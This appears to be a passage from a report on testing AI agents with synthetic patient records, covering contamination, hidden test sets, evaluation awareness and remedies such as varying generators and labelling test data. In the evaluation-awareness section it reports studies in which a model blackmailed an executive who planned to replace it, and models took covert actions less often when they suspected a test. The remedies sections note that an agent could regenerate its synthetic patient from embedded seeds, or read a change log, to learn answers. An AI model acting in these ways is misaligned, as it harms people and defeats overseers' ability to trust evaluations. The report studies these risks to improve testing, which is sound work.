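| Rank correlation between versions | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Kimi improved slightly on diagnosis, and GPT-5.3 had the largest drop of all when finding relevant sections in its own text. If a familiar style helped, Kimi should have done worse and GPT-5.3 better, so these results are decent evidence against a large advantage from style.

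The rank correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Park and colleagues say the order of the models was preserved on three tasks, but with four models, a correlation of 0.8 means that two adjacent models swapped places. A random order would match the original at least that well one time in six.

The models' order changed a lot on the retrieval task, which involves finding relevant sections. All four models scored lower on the new text, by 0.058 to 0.144, although only the drop for Opus was statistically significant. Changing the writer moved scores by more than the gap between the models on the main test set, where all four were within 0.035 of each other. A ranking of similar models on this task may therefore depend on who wrote the notes.

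### Tests that a model has already read

Contamination means that test material was in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Synthetic Hospital is exposed to this because, although its patients are new, the researchers built them from 5,602 publicly available exam questions and copied much of the text word for word. A model trained on the question and answer behind patient 1973's second visit could recognise the case and recall the diagnosis. Park and colleagues don't appear to have tested for this.

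One possible test for memorisation is to change the findings that decide the diagnosis. Patient 1973 was confused and had extremely high blood sugar, and the answer was a hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state. If the record were changed to show strongly acidic blood and high ketones, the evidence would point to diabetic ketoacidosis, a different crisis. A model that still gave the original answer might have memorised the question, or it might have missed the new results. Testing the model on an unfamiliar case with the same results would help to separate these two explanations.

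Holding back some patients helps only in part. Park and colleagues divided theirs into three groups:

| Group | Patients | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public test | 200 | Released |
| Training | 800 | Released |
| Held out | 268 | Available only through the researchers' scorer |

No exam question is used in more than one group, and 46% of the diagnoses in the held-out group never occur in the training group. This stops a model from memorising the held-out answers from the release and tests whether training on some patients helps with others. But the questions behind the held-out patients are as public as the rest, and the researchers released their code, so someone could use both to rebuild many of the hidden answers.

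PatientFlowSynth has a similar gap. Cuturrufo and colleagues published 191 of their synthetic patients, kept 34 private, and used no public exam questions. But the private patients' tasks come from the same 18 templates and 22 clinical codes, and the code that builds the tasks is public. A developer could generate thousands of similar tasks and train an agent on them. The private patients would then show whether the agent can handle a new chart, but not a new kind of question.

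The researchers haven't yet used the private group to rank models. Their main study included it, though, so GPT-5.6 Luna has already searched those patients' charts. Running a hosted model on private data gives the model's provider a copy, and the tester has to rely on a contract to keep that copy out of training.

Someone who has the seed and settings for a Synthea dataset can regenerate its records. Brown University's *SyntheticRI 2026* (2026) gives the exact commands, including the seed 20260508, for populations of 1,000 and 300,000 Rhode Islanders. Publishing these is good practice for a shared dataset but would defeat the purpose of a private one. Synthea writes the seeds and version into the text of each Patient resource, so an agent that could run code might in principle regenerate its own patient and read facts that the chart leaves out, such as an undiagnosed disease. The agent would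 need Synthea and the original settings, and there is no report of one trying this. Deleting the text that contains the seeds and version removes the risk.

Real records can be contaminated too. Several of the agent studies use the same 100 Boston patients, whose de-identified records anyone can download.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent can guess that it is in a test without having seen that test before. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Whether models can detect tests and whether detection changes their behaviour are separate questions, and the evidence on each is different.

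In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of evaluations and real use from 61 datasets. They asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on chats, which suggests that agent tests are easier to spot.

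The researchers asked the question directly, so the result doesn't show how often a model would consider it unprompted. The result also doesn't show how a model would behave.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, compares how a model behaved when it concluded that a situation was real and when it concluded that it was a test. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company and discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test. Because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, something else about its reasoning could have affected both that conclusion and its action.

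Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of cause in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. By intervening in the models' written reasoning, they also found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common, while its absence made them more common. Some of the improvement from training may therefore have come from models noticing the tests.

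These models are now old, and current ones are probably better at spotting tests. The behaviour studies also measured misconduct, which a model has an obvious reason to avoid when someone is watching. It's less clear that suspecting a test would make an agent read a chart more accurately. It might search more thoroughly, and then the test would overstate its performance in a hospital. Or it might take less care because no patient could be harmed.

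Nobody appears to have measured whether agents working in health records can recognise or exploit synthetic ones. In the Synthetic Hospital study, physicians couldn't reliably tell synthetic charts from real ones, but they read formatted notes. An agent may instead receive the raw Patient resource. It can also get clues from outside the chart, such as a request to answer with one of four fixed labels in JSON, which few clinicians would make.

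The experiment would be easy to run. A tester could make two copies of Ruth Calder's chart with identical clinical data, one under her ordinary name and the other under "Ruth412 Calder87", with a 555 phone number and the "Generated by Synthea" text. In some runs, the tester would ask the agent whether the patient was real. In others, the tester would give it only the usual task and record what it did, including how many searches it made and whether it checked the status of each result. If the agent recognised the obvious fake but worked the same way on both charts, those clues wouldn't matter for that task. However, the agent might suspect a test in both versions, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding a clear difference.

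### Remedies and their costs

Varying the generator makes it harder for an agent to exploit patterns specific to one program. MITRE's *Customizing Synthea Data* describes several ways to do this without rewriting Synthea. A one-line override can change a probability, such as the 8.6% chance that a male patient gets appendicitis. Testers can also supply a different population, edit modules, or alter fields as the program exports them. Overrides take the least effort, but they change how often events occur without changing the codes or format. Editing modules can change more, but MITRE warns that modules depend on one another in ways that aren't obvious, so removing one can cause errors or crashes.

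A second generator with a different design would be a stronger check, though the tester would have to adapt the tasks and the grader to it. If an agent did worse on the second generator's patients, the tester would still have to find out whether the agent had exploited the first generator or the new patients were harder.

Perturbed real records avoid the patterns a generator produces, but they bring back the privacy restrictions and the need for clinical review, and the edits can leave traces of their own. Cuturrufo and colleagues log each change to a chart in a Provenance resource, FHIR's record of where data came from. The log is useful for auditing, but an agent that could read it would learn which record determines the answer, so testers should keep such logs off the server that the agent searches.

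A tester can easily generate new patients with Synthea by choosing a new seed. Keeping the seed secret protects against memorised charts but not against familiar templates, so someone also has to write new kinds of task. For a dataset like Synthetic Hospital, new patients would require unpublished exam questions, which cost money to commission. Keeping everything private also prevents other teams from checking the answers for mistakes.

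Realistic identifiers remove the most obvious clues that a record is synthetic, but Synthea uses fake ones to avoid confusion with real people. A made-up phone number may belong to someone, and an agent with a messaging tool could contact them about a stranger's diabetes. A realistic Social Security number could match a living person's. If Ruth's chart ended up in a hospital's working system by mistake, staff might try to call her in for her overdue HbA1c test. If it appeared online, the hospital might have to investigate a data breach that never happened. In either case, a chart under the name "Ruth412 Calder87" would cause much less confusion.

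A tester can reduce these risks by using phone numbers reserved for fiction and by isolating the simulated hospital from real messaging systems. HL7 also defines a security label, HTEST, for test health data. The stored records can carry this label so that people and other software can identify the patients as fake, while the harness removes it from each reply to the agent.
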